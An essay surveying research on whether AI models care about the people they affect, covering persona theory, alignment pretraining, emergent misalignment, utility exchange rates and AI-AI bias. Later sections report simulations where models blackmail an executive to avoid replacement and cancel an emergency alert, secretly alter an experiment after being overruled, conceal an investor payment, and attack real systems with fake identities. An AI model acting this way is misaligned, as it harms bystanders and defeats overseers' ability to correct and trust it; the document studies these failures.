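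The actress also has a life outside her role, with wishes she had before she learned it. If a network's actions are simply its predictions of what a character would do, nobody has shown that it has a comparable life. But whether someone really has a trait matters to the people affected only if it could change what that person does. If a woman could predict what a conscientious nurse would do in any situation and always did it, her patients would get conscientious care whatever she felt. Likewise, if she drove as she predicted a drunk driver would, she would be just as dangerous as one.

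Such a system might stop acting as a good character would. Its predictions could fail in situations that people have hardly written about, such as having access to every message in a company. A user could bring out a different character. Training could also have given the network aims of its own, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They argue in their book that AIs end up with strange preferences.

The assumption that a model's actions are predictions of what a character would do fits a pretrained model with a suitable prompt better than it fits an assistant of 2026, which has also been trained with rewards for finishing tasks. These rewards strengthen whatever behavior earned them, even if the character would not have behaved that way, so the model might begin to depart from the character.

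Marks and colleagues report a test which suggests that a model is not entirely separate from the Assistant character it plays. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it came up heads, the model was to work out the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice. If it came up tails, the model was to write a program for poisoning a city's water to cause the most harm. The message broke off just before the result, so the model was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks and sides of the coin, it gave a substantially higher probability to the result that led to the task the Assistant preferred, while the pretrained model it came from usually put the probability near 50%.

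Training the network to play the Assistant apparently also changed its predictions outside that role, so that it predicted coin tosses would fall the safe way. Playing a kind nurse on stage would not change an actress's predictions like this. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations: the network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or the network may have learned to predict stories that go the Assistant's way. The first would mean that the network had become more like the character it plays. Even so, predicting that a coin will fall the safe way is only weak evidence that the network would protect a city's water.

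### Observations that would favour each side

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the problem of unfalsifiability in its title is real. An AI's kind behavior in ordinary use is consistent with both a kind character and a convincing act, so researchers need cases where the two explanations predict different behavior.

One such case separates people's interests from their approval. Researchers could have doctors write down which replies about lumps would help patients, have ordinary raters mark the model's replies during training, and then check whether the finished model's replies match the doctors' judgments or the raters'. If they matched the doctors' judgments on subjects where the raters had been misled, that would support the hopeful version of Wentworth's argument. The model would resemble the genie if its replies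 matched the raters' judgments even though a probe showed that it represented the reassuring reply as dangerous.

Steering could test whether a concept of harm affects a model's choices as well as its predictions. Suppose an agent would earn a reward for deleting a server that a rescue team relies on. If researchers strengthen the agent's representation of harm to the team and it then keeps the server, the concept plays some part in the decision. This alone would not show that the agent respects the team's interests, because a trickster also changes his plans when he learns that his victim is likely to suffer and complain. The agent would also have to avoid harm across many tasks, including those where nobody could complain.

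When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. It had apparently drawn on a character from its training text, since paperclips are the stock example in writing about dangerous AI and it is very hard to see how post-training would have rewarded an interest in them. An aim that no human or fictional character has would better support Yudkowsky and Soares's view, especially if it persisted whichever character the model played. So far, post-trained models mostly show no stable goals outside conversations. For example, given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a computer file and continued the file.

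Researchers could test the dispute between Barnett and Soares in a different way. They could use a model's moral judgements to score plans, run a powerful search for the highest-scoring plans, and have people examine the results. If the top plans were still good after a search through billions, human-level judgement would look like an adequate guide. If they became more harmful as the search widened, Soares would be right that answers to ordinary dilemmas do not specify what is worth pursuing.

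All these tests are less informative if the system can tell it is being tested, because a deceptive system would behave well while being watched. Researchers would learn more from cases where the model's internal activity or written reasoning gave evidence that it believed the people involved were real.

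## How models treat people in experiments and in use

Most tests of a model's conduct don't separate what it knows about people from how its training has disposed it to act. An experiment can help separate the two by changing the training while keeping nearly all the writing about people the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by varying the training text about AIs.

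### Reading about good and bad AIs

The researchers compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then from 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The first version got this text unaltered. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI. The third and fourth got the unaltered text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots, in which an AI faced a temptation. The AI gave in to the temptation in the third version's documents and behaved well in the fourth's.

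The test had 4,174 questions. Each question told the model it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each version of the model picked the bad action.

| What the model read about AIs | Questions with matching invented documents | Other questions |
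|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The first and last versions were trained on the same web text about people, so better general knowledge of people is unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%. But the added documents also explained why the AI had rejected the bad action, so they may have taught the model something about harm as well as about AIs.

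All four versions then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still picked the bad action 34% of the time, while the version trained on text about good AIs picked it 9% of the time. Oddly, the version trained on text about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training if the model's earlier training included plenty of it.

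The main weakness is that the models only chose between two written answers. They were too small to carry out long tasks, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that shapes leading assistants. Many of the questions were also about deceiving developers or gaining power, so they tested obedience to overseers more than care for bystanders.

### Narrow training with broad effects

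Developers can also change a model's behavior after pretraining, using far less text, and sometimes do so by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They trained several other models in a similar way. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for writing code. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment.

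Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, so the insecure code alone was not the cause. In the harmful examples, the assistant wronged someone who trusted it. None of those examples showed anyone being enslaved or insulted, so the model must already have connected planting a security hole with other ways of mistreating people. A change that made harmful behaviour more likely in general would have fitted the examples about as well as a rule about code, and may have been easier to learn.

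This suggests that the model had something like a general concept of harming people, and that training can turn it towards either avoiding or causing harm. But the evidence is indirect. The training may instead have made the model play a villainous character who writes bad code and despises people, as the persona selection account would predict.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of the models' earlier safety training. Erosion should make a model more likely to help with harmful requests, but it is less obvious why it would also cause hostility that nobody requested. Still, a pretrained model can continue a story in the voice of a murderous computer, and weakening whatever kept that voice out of its answers might be enough to cause the hostility.

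Tice and colleagues report that later work also found emergent misalignment in realistic post-training. They tried to prevent it by including text about good AIs in the pretraining data, but this did not work. One of the best defences, similar to Betley's teaching examples, is to give the model an explicit context for the bad behaviour during training. This makes the behaviour less likely to spread to other situations.

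### Whose lives and whose writing models prefer

A model might avoid harming people in general and still count some of them for less. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such differences by having models choose between pairs of outcomes, for example saving some number of lives in one country or a different number in another. They gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the model's choices favour that outcome. For lives in each country X, they fitted the curve

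U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

where N is the number of lives and a_X and b_X are constants. On this curve, each doubling of the number of lives adds the same utility. The exchange rate between two countries comes from finding the numbers of lives that have equal utility. If a is the same for both, one life in country 2 is worth

e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

lives in country 1.

GPT-4o's choices ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. Its survey answers had leaned towards those of Western populations, so sharing a population's opinions evidently doesn't make a model favour its members. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such results as evidence of deeply ingrained biases.

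But the formula can turn small differences into large exchange rates. If a is 0.5, a gap of 0.5 between the two values of b makes one life worth about 2.7 others, and a gap of 1.5 makes it worth about 20. The formula would magnify errors in the fitted constants in the same way.

Critics also object that the results may depend on the prompt. A model that has to pick one of two options cannot reply that the lives count equally, so it may choose based on a trivial feature of the wording. If choices about lives are as unstable as some of the survey answers that Nguyen and Ahmad collected, the exchange rates reflect the prompts as much as the model. GPT-4o is also old, so its ranking is weak evidence about the models of 2026. A more direct test would give an agent a limited supply of medicine to distribute, without mentioning that nationality was under study, and record who got it.

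Another study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024; journal version 2025) by Walter Laurito and colleagues, tested whether models are biased against humans as a group. The researchers showed models two texts about the same product or scientific paper, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly preferred the GPT text. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents that help make hiring or buying decisions could discriminate against humans as a group without anyone intending it.

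One objection is that the GPT texts may have been better. For comparison, the researchers recorded how often people preferred them, because a preference that people share looks more like a judgement of quality. The choice of texts and human judges remained debated, and Laurito and colleagues discussed both in a published reply to a critic.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable sign that each model was favouring its own work. The method compares how often each model, as a judge, prefers each model's texts to human ones. In an invented example, model A prefers its own texts to human ones 80% of the time and model B's texts 70% of the time. Model B prefers A's texts 75% of the time and its own 65%. Both models often choose their own texts, but (80 + 65) − (70 + 75) is 0, so neither shows a bias towards its own work. The percentages differ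 because A's texts are more popular with both judges, and A as a judge likes all model-written text slightly more than B does.

A shared preference for a certain style would still hurt a job applicant who wrote her own letter. But this could happen without the judge having any attitude towards her, because the judge compares two texts and may not take into account who wrote them.

### When a person stands in a model's way

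In "Agentic Misalignment", a set of simulations published in 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. The models had plenty of information about the person at risk. In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an agent that manages a fictional company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global outlook and will replace Alex that afternoon with a model that shares this outlook. It also learns that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

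Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed him only after the researchers added a little to the prompt, and then in 12% of runs. None of the models misbehaved when Alex faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

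In another scenario, which Anthropic calls more extreme and more artificial, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die without help, and some models canceled the emergency alert.

Ignorance does not explain the blackmail, because models in these simulations acknowledged that what they were doing was unethical and did it anyway, often even when their instructions directly forbade it. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 worked out that the executive was married, wanted to keep the affair secret and was therefore open to pressure. It listed five possible actions with their advantages and drawbacks, then chose blackmail.

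Critics usually say the scenarios were contrived. The designers deliberately removed honest options, such as by making the rest of the board unreachable, and Anthropic says models preferred ethical options when they had them. A model might also have recognised the plot of a thriller and continued it. But when Anthropic told Claude to first judge whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it said the situation was real.

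#### Where newer models stand

In 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on this evaluation, with no blackmail. Anthropic now thinks the blackmail by earlier models came largely from pretraining. Its post-training for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of conversations and did too little to change how they acted when they had tools and a task.

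Training a model on examples of good conduct in similar scenarios helped surprisingly little, lowering the average rate of misconduct in three kinds of test from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, even though in these the user faced a moral dilemma and the model only gave advice. Narrow training in good advice therefore improved conduct elsewhere, the reverse of what happened with insecure code. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This supports Tice and colleagues' result with evidence from a more capable model.

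The perfect scores are hard to interpret because the scenario is now famous. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic chose not to report full results for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it usually recognised this even when it did not say so. *Teaching Claude why* acknowledges that Anthropic's methods cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

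In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other failures in newer models. In one simulation, a research team overrules the model's objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment or its records in 11 of 20 runs while making the work look legitimate. In the main example, it admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most of them interfered openly in some runs. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for setups that would produce failures, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. Gemini also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

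### Agents that acted on real people

The people in all these simulations were fictional. In August 2026, the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, described a case involving real people. Seven models attempted a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in all. In ten of those attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

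In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to approve harmful code. A human reviewer caught the code and refused it, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. AISI had also given it internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Willison (2026) thinks these choices made the attacks entirely unsurprising.

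AISI has not established whether the agent thought the maintainer was part of the test. It calls the evidence mixed, and says in its technical report that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but apparently concluded that the developers it found there were part of the exercise.

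#### What the agents believed

Anthropic examined this question more closely in four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In July 2026, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

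During its incident, Mythos 5 clearly described new evidence as a sign of the real internet after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise real systems quite well, but it seldom did so in the middle of a task that required the opposite conclusion, much as people may persuade themselves of what they need to believe.

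Anthropic also reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, and changed the evidence it saw. With stronger signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only a flat statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and the model still looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of runs.

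Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the internet, then discovered its mistake and stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran that moment.

The sources show that some agents described real targets as part of a test, but not that the agents would have left those targets alone if they had judged the evidence fairly. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before doing so, the newer models always said that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is weak evidence about what they would do to real people.

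Other developers' agents have caused similar trouble. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, covers an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Lynch and colleagues recount a case outside any evaluation in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

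### Failures of knowledge and failures to act on it

Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that sees the harm and proceeds. The two can be hard to tell apart. In one of their simulations, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company. It tells 11 investors that $180,000 is left to share out, then finds a $35,000 payment to the founder himself. When an investor questions the figure, it drafts a reply that leaves out the payment, and it later removes the payment from the records at the founder's request. It refuses only when he asks for false board minutes.

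GPT-5.5 never wrote in this run that it was helping to hide a fraud. In another run, it recognised that the notice would mislead investors and refused to send it. In a third, it disobeyed the founder and warned them. It could therefore recognise the harm to investors, but whether it did seems to have depended on small differences between runs.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure by supplying the missing fact and seeing whether the model's conduct changes. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its failure came at least partly from ignorance. The preference for AI-written text may also be closer to ignorance, if the judges never considered the writers. Researchers could test this by telling the judges that a person's income depended on the choice.

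The blackmail was a failure in how the models used their knowledge. They knew what the executive feared and threatened him with it, so knowing more about him would only have made the threat more effective. Training other models on insecure code presumably changed their conduct but not how much they knew about people. Nobody has shown which explanation of GPT-4o's ranking of lives is right, or whether the ranking would affect what it did.

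Mythos 5 shows both kinds of failure. A plain statement of fact could stop it, but weaker evidence changed what it said much more than what it did. Reminders of its limits also quickly became less effective. When Anthropic reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch immediately before its next step, it stopped in 90% of reruns. When the same reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%, although the reminder was still in its context.
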